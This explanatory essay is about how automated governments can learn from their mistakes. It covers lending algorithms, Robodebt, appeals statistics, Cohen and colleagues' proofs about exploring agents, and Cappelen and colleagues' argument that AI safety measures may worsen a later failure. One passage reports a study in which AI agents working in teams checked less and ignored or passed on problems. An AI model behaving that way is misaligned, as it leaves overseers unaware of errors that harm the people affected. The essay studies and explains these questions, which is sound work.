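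Suppose the faultless city makes small loans to residents who have fallen behind on their rent. Software predicts each applicant's chance of repaying, and the city lends to anyone whose predicted chance is at least 75%. Out of 1,000 applicants, 600 have a credit history. The software gives them a 90% chance, which is correct. The other 400 are recent arrivals with no credit history. The software gives them a 60% chance, but 85% of them would repay.

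| | Applicants | Would repay | Would not repay | City's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a credit history | 600 | 540 | 60 | lend |
| Without a credit history | 400 | 340 | 60 | refuse |

The city's records contain 600 loans, of which 540 were repaid, so the software seems to be right 90% of the time. But the city also refused 400 people, 340 of them wrongly, and it has no record of those errors. Across all 1,000 applicants, the software made the right decision for only 600, or 60%.

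If the city had lent to everybody, 88% of the loans would have been repaid. This repayment rate is slightly lower than the city's actual rate, but the city would have made 120 errors instead of 400. An official who compared only the two repayment rates would therefore prefer the policy that made more errors.

Real lenders have this problem. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, researchers have found that testing a lending algorithm on approved applicants gives a misleading picture of its accuracy and fairness for all applicants. The Emirates' tax-auditing agent could have the same problem if it ever chose which companies to audit, because underpayment by unaudited companies would go undetected.

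Selective labels are less of an obstacle when the right decision depends on facts that already exist. Nobody can know whether a refused borrower would have repaid, but a second official can usually work out whether a refused claimant met the conditions for a benefit. The city can therefore recover the missing evidence on benefit decisions if it pays for a second review.

### One rule for everybody

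Human officials also create selective labels, but they disagree with one another, and their disagreements contain information. Suppose that before the city buys the software, two caseworkers handle its loans, and each receives 1,000 applicants at random. The lenient one makes 700 loans, of which 70 go unpaid. The strict one makes 500, of which 30 go unpaid.

If the lenient caseworker lends to everyone the strict one would have accepted, the difference between them is 200 extra loans. Of these, 160 were repaid, a rate of 80%. That is above the city's minimum of 75%, so the strict caseworker should have made those loans too. The city has learned something about the people the strict caseworker refused, without running an experiment.

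The comparison works because applicants were assigned to caseworkers at random. It would not have been valid if caseworkers had picked their own applicants. Economists can similarly use a central bank's random mistakes to estimate the Phillips curve.

Once the software replaces both caseworkers, every applicant with the same file gets the same answer. The 200 people in the middle all get loans or all get refusals, so there is no second group to compare them with. Replacing many offices' practices with one national system can have the same effect. In their announcement, the Emirates praise a new code for government services because it replaces "fragmented approaches" with a single federal model. Any variation would then have to be deliberate. Officials could still introduce it, and at the same meeting the cabinet approved a guide that recommends pilots.

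Inconsistent decisions are hard to defend to the applicants who lost by them. In the example, whether an applicant got a loan depended on who handled the file in one case out of five. Australia is changing its National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support, partly because of such inconsistency. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) attributes inconsistent decisions and a growing number of disputes to the lack of a standard way to record people's needs. Under the new system, an official approves a total budget based on a standard assessment and a method fixed in the rules.

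The change also narrows what an appeal can reveal. A reviewer checks whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the official applied the method correctly. If both are in order but the budget still doesn't pay for enough care, the fault lies in the method, and the review will find no error.

Critics fear that appeals will achieve even less than this. In press reports that Senator Jordon Steele-John tabled in the Parliament of Australia, Guardian Australia reported that staff were told at an internal briefing that a computer program would generate the plans and that they would have no discretion to amend them. According to a second tabled report, staff were also told that the appeals tribunal could send a plan back for another assessment but not change it. The department's later fact sheet presents the tribunal's role as unchanged, saying that the tribunal has the same powers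 as the original decision-maker and can arrange a new assessment.

### Decisions that produce their own evidence

Missing data is one problem, and another is that decisions create data. Suppose two districts of the city have equal amounts of drug dealing, but last year's recorded offences happened to be higher in the north. The software sends 60 patrols to the north and 40 to the south. Each patrol records ten offences, so the new figures are 600 and 400. If the software then divides next year's patrols in proportion to recorded offences, it will send 60 and 40 again. The same split will repeat every year, and each year's figures will seem to confirm that the north has more drug dealing.

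This applies to offences that police find by looking for them. Victims report burglaries whether or not police patrol the area, so burglary figures would give the city some independent evidence, as would a survey of residents about crime.

Retraining software on the results of its own decisions can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, and every applicant of that type succeeds. If the designers refit the model to these results, the best fit is the most extreme version they allow. More data of the same kind cannot correct this because it never includes anyone the model refused.

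Language models may carry old decisions into new ones, because developers often give a model similar past cases to consult before it decides. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested this with the Chinese model DeepSeek on 65 borderline public-policy cases. The model approved 11.5 percentage points more of the new cases when the past cases were labelled "approve" instead of "deny", with a plausible range of 2 to 21 points. The effect was about 4 points on cases that were not borderline. A mistaken refusal this year could therefore make similar refusals more likely next year, and after enough of them the mistake would look like settled practice.

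### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair

Two scandals suggest that governments don't always learn quickly from errors that cost people money, even though the people affected usually notice. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, cite both scandals in an opinion piece that calls the Emirates' plan reckless.

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion that they did not lawfully owe. It divided each person's annual income in tax records evenly across the year and compared the result with the fortnightly earnings they had declared. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the second half. His income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat him as having earned that average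 while he was on benefits and declaring no earnings. He would then get a letter about a debt and have to find old payslips to disprove it.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Its report shows that ignorance was not the main problem, because government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. Recipients complained in large numbers once the letters went out. In 2017, members of the appeals tribunal began to rule that an average does not prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

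Each of those rulings cancelled one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal to a higher level, where a ruling would have been public and harder to ignore. It kept using the same formula for everyone else. The commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. The government stopped using averaging only in late 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court.

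The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes. A self-learning program helped select claims for checking and treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials did much of the remaining damage by reading the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they could not prove they had paid a small part of the childcare costs.

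A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. Some parents had appealed as far as the country's highest administrative court, which upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. A lawyer at the tax authority had advised in 2017 that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on the advice.

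In both countries, people noticed the errors and somebody inside government traced them to their cause. In Australia, the information went no further than the individual file. In the Netherlands, it reached a court that could have corrected the error but approved it, so officials could truthfully say they were following the law. A few thousand more false debts would not have removed either obstacle.

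The victims' behaviour could also hide the errors. Someone who paid a false debt because it was too hard to dispute left the same record as someone who owed the money. A department that measures success by the money it recovers would count both payments as successes for the software.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh argue that automation makes such mistakes worse because a caseworker's error harms one person, while an agent's can harm thousands before anybody notices. The scale of Robodebt supports this. Officials had previously followed up about 20,000 income discrepancies a year, while the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. But the false debts took four years to stop mostly because of delays by lawyers, managers and ministers, not because of the software.

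### The case for logged decisions

Software also has advantages in correcting errors, starting with the records it keeps. A caseworker might write two lines in a file and forget the rest by the end of the week. In the Emirates, every federal AI agent must connect to what Al Olama calls a control tower, which logs the agent's actions and reasoning so that humans and other AI systems can audit them.

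With a full log, officials can rerun old decisions. If a city discovers that its benefits software mishandles income from a second job, it can run the corrected version on every claim from the past five years, list everyone who should have received a different answer, and pay anyone it underpaid without waiting for complaints. No one could do this with five years of decisions by 300 caseworkers, who all made different mistakes. When the Australian government stopped using income averaging to calculate welfare debts, it could identify the affected debts because one formula had produced them. It announced that it would refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million.

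Uniform decisions can even make some comparisons easier. Suppose the city gives home care to everyone who scores at least 50 on an assessment. People who score 49 are nearly identical to those who score 50, but don't get care. If they are hospitalized far more often, the cut-off is probably too high. The comparison only works when the city can observe the outcome for both groups, as it can with hospital admissions, so it would not help with the loans.

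Similarly, a replay can show that new software would have lent money to 340 more people, but not whether they would have repaid.

Someone also has to read the logs and act on what they find. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent, even when each member behaves well on its own. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who each leave an emergency to someone else. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but making one agent responsible for safety did.

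An automated government would consist of many such agents. If one assesses income, another calculates the benefit and a third writes the letter, each could leave it to the others to question an odd-looking figure. The Emirates' plan to have AI systems audit the agents may therefore work much better if a particular agent or official is responsible for each kind of error.

Some automated systems refer doubtful answers to a person before acting. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) tested one on 11 appeals about medical treatments that had been refused approval. Two ordinary agent designs got five or six of the cases wrong and acted on those answers without alerting anyone. Seck's design got 10 of the 11 right and sent the other to a human reviewer before acting. The test was very small and was run by the design's own inventor. Still, a system that is wrong 10% of the time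 but flags its doubtful answers leaves far better evidence of its errors than one that is wrong 5% of the time and reports the same confidence in every answer.

Publishing a description of the software is not enough to reveal all its dangers. Many Dutch cities keep public registers of the algorithms they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked eight people, including city staff, ombudsmen and campaigners, to map how one city's welfare software fitted into the work around it. They identified dangers that the register did not reveal, such as wrongful refusals and claimants' inability to contest them.

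### Appeals as a sample of errors

Appeals are the most natural source of evidence about wrongful refusals, because people who appeal have a reason to look for mistakes. Britain has detailed figures on appeals about Personal Independence Payment (PIP), its main disability benefit. Human officials decide these claims, but a government that automated the decisions would rely on the same kind of evidence.

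Claimants who disagree with a decision must ask the department to reconsider it before they can appeal to an independent tribunal. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* reports how many people get through each stage. At the rates for 2025–26, about 740 of every 1,000 people who complete a reconsideration see no change. Of these, around 326 appeal and around 414 do not. Around 212 of those who appeal win.

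If the people who gave up had been as likely to win as those whose appeals were heard, there would have been about 270 more successful appeals. Their cases were probably weaker on average, but nobody knows by how much, since no tribunal heard them. This is another example of selective labels, but here the evidence is missing because of the claimant's decision rather than the government's.

As a result, the same system can look almost faultless or very poor. *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* reports that tribunals overturned 3% of initial PIP decisions made after an assessment between 2021 and 2025. Yet 65% of the appeals decided in 2025–26 succeeded. The first figure is low partly because few people appeal, and the second is high partly because those who do have unusually good cases, so neither figure measures the share of decisions that were wrong.

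The city could estimate the share of its decisions that are wrong by having experienced officials re-examine a random sample, including decisions that nobody appealed. If it decided 100,000 claims a year and 8% were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would usually put the estimate within 2 percentage points of the true figure. At two hours per claim, the review would take 2,000 hours, or a little over a year's work for one person.

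AI is now changing who appeals. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that British tribunals received 46,000 benefit appeals between April and June 2026, up 55% from 30,000 a year earlier. *Flood warning*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, links the growth in appeals since 2022 to AI tools that help people write them. The timing fits only loosely, because the number of appeals was fairly stable from 2022 until the autumn of 2025, long after the first tools appeared. Most of the increase came later and coincided with the arrival of capable AI agents. The official statisticians think it is too early to say whether the rise will last.

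Similar reports are coming from other countries. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in demand for a public service to AI. Some German social courts blame AI for most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and some submissions there ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues stress that their method cannot prove AI caused any of the surges, and that demand for some of the services began to rise before ChatGPT existed.

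If AI does help more people appeal, it could help or hinder learning from mistakes. Some of the 414 people who gave up may have had good cases but no energy for the paperwork, and their appeals would make the evidence more complete. But AI also makes weak complaints easier to write. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* describes British councils and other public bodies struggling with long, repetitive complaints, including one of about 200 pages. An official reading a complaint that long may miss the paragraph that identifies a real fault.

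The success rate of the new appeals would help to settle this. Claimants won 60% of hearings between April and June 2026, the same share as a year earlier. But an average case takes 37 weeks, so most of these claimants had appealed before the sharpest part of the rise. The unchanged share is therefore only weak evidence that the extra appeals are as strong as the old ones.

Governments under pressure may respond in ways that remove evidence of their errors. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had already added obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases, and note that Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Fees, limits on the number of claims and compulsory in-person visits are quick to introduce and effective, but they deter poorer and less confident people more than others. If a benefits office charged for appeals, it would soon receive fewer, and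 anyone who measured errors by counting appeals would think its decisions had improved.

A slower alternative is to make appeals easier to process, for example by replacing free text with structured forms. If every form recorded which fact the claimant disputed, the city could also see within weeks that 300 people had complained about how its software treated income from a second job. It would still need a rule that someone must examine the software after a certain number of successful appeals on the same point, because Robodebt's managers also had successful appeals to learn from and did not act on them.

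### Keeping the evidence coming

Appeals cannot show which rejected applicants would have repaid a loan or done well in a job. To find out, somebody has to lend to or hire some of the people the software would normally refuse.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this idea on job applications to a Fortune 500 company. Ordinary screening software learns from the company's past interviewees and favours applicants who resemble the ones it hired. Li and colleagues instead built software that ranks applicants by an upper confidence bound, like the one for the city's training programmes, which gives a higher score to kinds of applicants the company has rarely interviewed.

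According to *Hiring as Exploration*, the exploring software chose a more diverse group of interviewees than the company's recruiters had, and the company was more likely to hire them. Ordinary software also improved the hiring rate, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. When Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicant quality over time, the exploring software was better at learning about those changes. Exploration therefore did not require worse results than the company was already getting.

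The study measured success by whether the company eventually hired the person. If the company's interviewers were prejudiced or bad at spotting talent, the software would learn to pick the candidates they favored. A city that copied the method would need to judge its software by an outcome the city didn't decide itself, such as whether people kept their jobs.

The city could also leave some decisions to chance. If it lent to 40 of its 400 newcomers at random, it would expect 34 of them to repay, instead of the 24 that the software predicts. That difference would be very unlikely to arise by luck, so the city would have good reason to start lending to the rest. If the software had been right all along, the trial would have cost 16 unpaid loans. (Whether it is fair to draw lots for such things is a separate question.)

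Cautious officials might prefer to randomise only borderline cases, where the expected loss from either choice is smallest, but this can miss the most serious errors. If the city drew lots only among applicants with a predicted chance of 70% to 80%, it would never lend to the newcomers, because the software places them at 60%. Errors made with high confidence fall far from the cutoff, so to find them the city would have to lend to at least a few people whom the software rates poorly.

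The city can also gather evidence while it introduces new software. If it starts with a few randomly chosen offices, the other offices provide a comparison, and any mistake harms fewer people. If the software is better than the old system, though, everyone in the remaining offices waits longer for the benefit. The Emirates plan to introduce agents in phases, and in October they opened a laboratory to test services with customers before launch. But a minister whose assessment depends on speed has a reason to keep the phases short, and some harms are slow to appear. A wrongly refused pension might take a year to reach a tribunal, while Dubai's utility converted most of its services in three months.

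An expiry date would also force a second look at the rule behind the software, which would lapse after, say, three years unless officials presented evidence that it worked. Inertia largely decided which letters the American cities kept sending. With an expiry date, inaction would end a bad rule instead of preserving it.

If rules expired unless renewed, good ones could also lapse through neglect, and claimants would find it harder to plan. Reviews can also become a formality. If Robodebt had come up for renewal in 2017, someone would have had to defend income averaging while tribunal members were rejecting it. But the officials who misled the Ombudsman would probably have written the evidence for the review.

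## Errors too large or too permanent to learn from

Every argument for learning from errors holds only if someone survives the error and can then change course. An expiry date, for example, can end a bad rule only if people are still there when the rule lapses and can still replace it with something better. A city can change course after losing money on a new bus route, but if it pumps its only aquifer dry, it may understand exactly what it did wrong and have no way to use that knowledge.

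The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this limit to humanity in *Existential Risks* (2002). He calls a risk endurable if its victims could recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it would kill them or cripple them for good. An existential risk is both terminal and global. It would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently destroy most of its potential. A world war with conventional weapons would be terminal for the people it killed, but humanity could endure it.

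Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work on existential risks because nobody could learn from the error. People have to foresee the danger and make sacrifices to prevent it, even though it may never happen. He doubts that existing institutions and attitudes are suited to this, since they developed in response to disasters that happened many times, such as earthquakes, epidemics and car accidents.

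Bostrom's earliest man-made example is the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but exploding a bomb was not a safe way to find out, so physicists at the time had to rely on calculation. Milder events can also provide evidence about some existential risks. Small meteors, for example, help astronomers estimate how often a very large one will hit the Earth. Bostrom thinks most of the serious risks have no such precedent.

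The sociologist Steve Fuller disagrees. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argues that humans lack the power to annihilate themselves but are strong enough to recover from their errors. He may be right, but humanity's record cannot settle the question, because anyone alive to consult it will find that humanity has survived every error so far, whether the danger was always small or people were lucky. As with the city's loans, the data cannot include the cases that would prove the policy wrong.

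### An agent that must try everything

The mathematics of exploration usually assumes that no single trial can make further trials impossible. In the job-training example, a rule that did well in every case needed at least 686 trials of the worse programme. If each of those trials had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the city, the city would have about an even chance of surviving them all.

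Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a much more general result about reinforcement learners. These are programs that choose actions, observe what happens and receive a reward, which here is always between 0 and 1. The proof does not rely on the common assumption that such a program can get from any situation to any other and so undo every mistake.

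They consider agents that are guaranteed to eventually do as well as anyone could from their current position, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This guarantee is undemanding in one way, because an agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if nobody could do better from there. But it is demanding in another, because it has to hold in every such environment, however strange.

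Suppose the agent stops trying some sequence of actions, such as climbing onto a roof and jumping off. Some possible world matches everything the agent has seen, but in that world the next jump leads to perfect rewards forever. An agent that never jumped again would do badly there, so it would not have the guarantee. An agent with the guarantee must therefore repeat every sequence of actions infinitely often, as long as it keeps getting the opportunity.

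Now suppose that some sequence has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time. The chance of surviving n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

which approaches zero as n grows. If ε is 1%, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%. The agent can escape only if it stops getting recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because almost any useful ability can also be dangerous. Psychiatric hospitals, they point out, know that patients can harm themselves even with a pen. The theorem states that, with probability 1, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. A slightly weaker version covers agents that become optimal only on average over time.

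The proof relies on Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven assumption, that no course of action in the real environment leads to almost perfect rewards from then on. An agent that knew it had reached such a heaven could safely stop exploring because no untried action could offer anything better. But if residents of the faultless city were only 90% as well off as possible, an agent with this guarantee would still have to keep exploring, even by jumping off roofs, in case that led to the remaining 10%.

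The theorem is a reason to give up the guarantee, which sensible people have never wanted. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. Adults who know some physics can rule out flying this way without trying it.

An agent that weighs probabilities can also decide to stop trying an uncertain action. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected discounted reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. If that action still gives nothing at step 100, the agent becomes 99% sure that it never will, and another try is no longer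 worth giving up 0.5.

Optimal-outcome governance does not require endless exploration. A government that maximises expected results can leave a dangerous option untried, even though it may then never find the best policy. People who defend the value of learning from mistakes have to accept this trade-off too, because a society cannot keep every route to improvement open and also ensure its own survival.

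### Leaving the exploring to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, who could be a human, and learns from what the mentor does. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. It has only a finite amount to learn, so this probability falls towards zero. If its planning horizon doesn't keep growing, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and it can do better because it uses what it has learned to make its own plans.

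The experiment placed Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid containing walls, machines that dispensed rewards, and traps that imposed a large penalty forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee outperformed the mentor on average. It also outperformed three agents that explored until they fell into traps, one with the strong guarantee and two that become optimal only on average over time. Mentee handed control to the mentor on only about 7% of its steps.

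This makes Mentee's exploration as safe as the mentor, but not its other decisions. It could still draw a false conclusion and enter a trap while trying to collect a reward. The approach also needs a mentor who knows enough to be a good one. Parents can let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck because adults have learned which falls are more dangerous. Humanity has no such mentor because no one has already explored its future.

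Cohen and colleagues think a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar, even if the mentor would not recognise the danger. A mentor who chooses the experiments could then be safer than one who only vetoes the agent's ideas. In automated governance, a city might similarly be safer if officials designed the trials and software analysed them than if software proposed strange new trials for officials to approve.

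### Trial and error, and trial without error

Fear of disaster can also stop people from trying anything new. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked this kind of caution for years, including in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In it, he objects to the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against error, which he thought would have ruled out the steam engine. Nobody can give such a guarantee for something new, because the list of conceivable harms is endless.

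Wildavsky added that refusing new risks leaves people with the old ones. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, but later models improve as engineers find and fix the faults. If people run fewer trials, they correct fewer of the existing errors.

Aaron Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety* (1988) compares two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting and preventing harm. He described it as "a mode of control by a central mind", as quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay about the book. Resilience means learning from harm how to recover in better shape. Wildavsky usually preferred resilience. An article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky on the economics website Econlib explains that anticipation works only if somebody knows what the harm will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires much less foresight, but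 it depends on general resources such as wealth, knowledge, energy and good communications.

Costly precautions can therefore reduce safety by using up those resources. The article quotes an estimate that a 15% rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker's life about as much as removing every hazard from the workplace. This probably overstates the benefit of extra money, since good health also helps people earn more. But costly precautions could still reduce safety even if the benefit were much smaller. A country that spent its whole health budget on preventing one rare disease would have none left to deal with a different one.

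Wildavsky also worried that trying to prevent every danger would concentrate risk. Only large organisations could afford to do it, and they would tend to respond to a surprise in the same way, so one mistake could harm everybody. Automated governance carries the same risk if a single system replaces hundreds of local offices. He wanted a country to use several sources of energy so that no single failure could cripple it, and a country could run several independent benefits systems for the same reason.

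In *Searching for Safety* he agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and in the letter he suggests guarding against only "the most likely or most dangerous" evils and dealing with the rest as they come. This exception is essential to his theory, because a large enough disaster would destroy the wealth, knowledge and organisations that make resilience possible.

But somebody has to decide in advance which dangers belong in the exception, and resilience doesn't help with that decision. So Wildavsky and Bostrom can agree on the principle and still disagree about how many dangers are large enough to need prevention. Better AI forecasts strengthen the case for anticipation because they make it more accurate and it takes fewer resources, although forecasters still struggle most with events that have no precedent.

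### Do small failures prevent large ones?

Another argument against preventing errors is that suppressing small failures eventually leads to a large one. When firefighters put out a forest fire, for example, they leave wood and undergrowth that will feed a later one. Fire researchers call this the suppression paradox.

*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes a different effect, called suppression bias. Firefighters can usually put out mild fires but not those that burn in extreme weather, so most of the fires that spread are severe. According to *The fire suppression bias*, a summary of the research, the US Forest Service stops nearly 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres, and the remaining 1% account for 98% of the area burned.

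Kreider and colleagues simulated millions of fires in conditions based on the forests of western North America. They ran each fire without suppression and with several kinds of suppression, keeping the weather and fuel the same. Under the most aggressive suppression, the average share of a fire that burned at high severity more than doubled. Average severity rose by as much as about a century of climate change would have raised it without suppression. The largest 1% of fires produced 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% when nobody fought the fires.

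These results do not show that small fires prevent large ones, because the model treated each fire separately, so putting one out could not leave more fuel for the next. Suppression also reduced the total area burned. Suppose a forest has nine mild fires of 100 acres each and one severe fire of 1,000 acres. Putting out the mild fires raises the severe share of the burned area from 53% to 100%, but the severe fire still burns 1,000 acres.

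Software that prevented most of a city's small failures would have the same effect on the record. Residents would hear only about serious failures and might think the city was becoming more dangerous, even as total harm fell. Kreider and colleagues believe suppression bias misleads people about fire in a similar way. Most people encounter only extreme fires, so they are less likely to see that milder ones can be useful and less willing to let any burn.

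Suppression can also make a growing problem look sudden. As the simulated climate became drier, the burned area doubled every 14 years under the most aggressive suppression and every 39 years without suppression. Less area burned with suppression, but the burned area grew faster because more and more fires were too intense to stop.

Other modelling suggests that firefighting is more effective. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* (2013), a study of Mediterranean landscapes, found that strong, active suppression could reduce the burned area by up to about 89%. A country deciding whether to fight small fires therefore has to weigh a large, immediate benefit against a danger that grows slowly.

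Preventing small forest fires raises the danger of a large one because fuel accumulates when nothing burns, and mild fires remove some of it. Without both conditions, preventing small failures does not raise the danger of a large one. For example, if two aircraft avoid a collision on Monday, flying on Tuesday is no more dangerous.

Even when danger does accumulate, people may be able to reduce it without waiting for an accident. Suppose a city has 10,000 births a year and keeps measles out by quarantining visitors. After 20 years without a case, about 200,000 young people would have no immunity, and one infected visitor missed by the quarantine could start an enormous outbreak. Small outbreaks would have left some of them immune, but vaccination would protect nearly all of them without making them ill. A city that relied on quarantine would be in great danger and one that vaccinated would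 not, even if neither had reported a case in 20 years.

Foresters can likewise burn undergrowth deliberately on cool, damp days. Kreider and colleagues also recommend progressive suppression, which means fighting intense fires harder than mild ones and letting some mild fires spread where safe. In their simulations, it reduced the share burning at high severity by about 15% compared with no suppression. It would also mean more frequent light smoke and may not be practical near homes.

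### The doomed climber

Some philosophers think work on AI safety could, like putting out small fires, make a later disaster worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will help her climb higher before it happens.

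Cappelen and colleagues' argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a serious failure will happen at some point, and they suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths as serious. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be. The third is that safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful by then. The fourth is that people shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse. Together, the premises imply that people should not provide the safety measures. The argument exempts ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because such instruments do not grow more dangerous over time. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, and challenge anyone who rejects its conclusion to say which premise is false.

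An optimist could deny that failure is certain, since safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, while destruction requires no such precision. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, and the later this happened, the worse it would be.

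Others would try to limit the damage, as a net does when a climber falls. Cappelen and colleagues think such measures would face the same obstacles and might also delay the first failure. But they concede that some could make a later failure less harmful. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would let the climber go higher but also help her slow her fall.

Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. The authorities can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, but they should obviously still do it, because it saves 2,000 lives and causes no extra deaths. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they doubt that AI is like this, since an early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent later ones.

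Suppose an AI becomes more powerful every year for ten years, after which its developers know how to make it permanently safe. A failure does one unit of harm in the first year, two in the second, and so on.

| Chance of failure each year | Expected harm if the first failure leads to a ban | Expected harm if development always continues |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (few safety measures) | 2.0 | 27.5 |
| 10% (moderate measures) | 3.0 | 5.5 |
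| 1% (excellent measures) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If the first failure leads to a ban, moderate safety measures increase the expected harm, consistent with the argument, but excellent ones reduce it. If developers continue after a failure, every improvement in safety reduces the expected harm. Without the ten-year limit, some failure would be certain, and the expected harm before a ban would be 2, 10 and 100 in the three rows. The safest option would then be the worst, so the argument depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain.

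The case for allowing small failures also depends on people learning from them. Robodebt continued for years after officials had evidence of its errors, and American voters did not reward preparation for floods even in places that had flooded. Cappelen and colleagues admit that they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a mild failure would change nothing while a severe one would end development for good. If that view is right, a society that allowed small failures would suffer them and still face the large one.

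The right attitude to accidents may depend on how people expect humanity to survive powerful AI. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that people who hope for a ban on more powerful AI should be ready to use accidents to win support for the ban, while people who hope to keep powerful AI under human oversight should try very hard to prevent accidents. Neither view gives people a reason to cause an accident.

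A commenter on the forum LessWrong objects that the climber is a poor analogy because the main safety measure many people want is a pause, which would keep the climber at four feet instead of helping her climb higher. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their argument. A pause could limit the danger before any disaster happens, as a deliberate burn does in a forest.

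### Which errors to allow

An error is a good candidate for a society to allow if the society could absorb its worst plausible result, and if people would notice it quickly and could then go back to the old policy and repair most of the harm. The error should also teach them something they could not have learned as well from a simulation, a forecast or somebody else's experience.

These conditions affect one another. Noticing an error quickly helps to keep it bounded. An error that harms ten people a week harms about 40 if officials notice it within a month, but 2,600 if they take five years. A policy can be easier to reverse than its effects. A city can cancel a new ambulance system in a day, but it cannot bring back a patient who died because the ambulance was late. When some of the harm would be permanent, the city needs a tighter limit on how many people could suffer it and a stronger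 reason to run the trial.

Suppose the faultless city lets new software set the bus timetable in a few randomly chosen districts for three months. The worst plausible result is that some people are late for work or lose a day's pay, which the city can reimburse. It can restore the old timetable overnight. Passengers will complain within days, and the city can compare the results with those in other districts. Any errors would be easily small and reversible enough to learn from, even if the new timetable turns out to be worse.

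Suppose the city gives similar software permanent control of its water supply and dismisses the engineers who could run it by hand. The software might choose a slightly cheaper treatment that lets lead dissolve from old pipes. Residents would not taste the lead, so the error could go unnoticed for years while affecting every home. Every district would have the same water, so the city could not compare districts to trace the cause. The city could later change the treatment, but it could not undo the damage to children's brains, and it might have trouble finding anyone who still knew how to run the system.

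The water plan fails the test because of how the city would carry it out, and most of its faults can be fixed. The city could first use the software only for advice, then let it control one small treatment plant, with limits on the chemicals it could change and frequent tests for lead at people's taps. It could also keep enough engineers to take over from the software, and have them practise doing so. The same approach would suit handing over larger decisions, where the worst error would be to lock in bad values and lose the power to change them.

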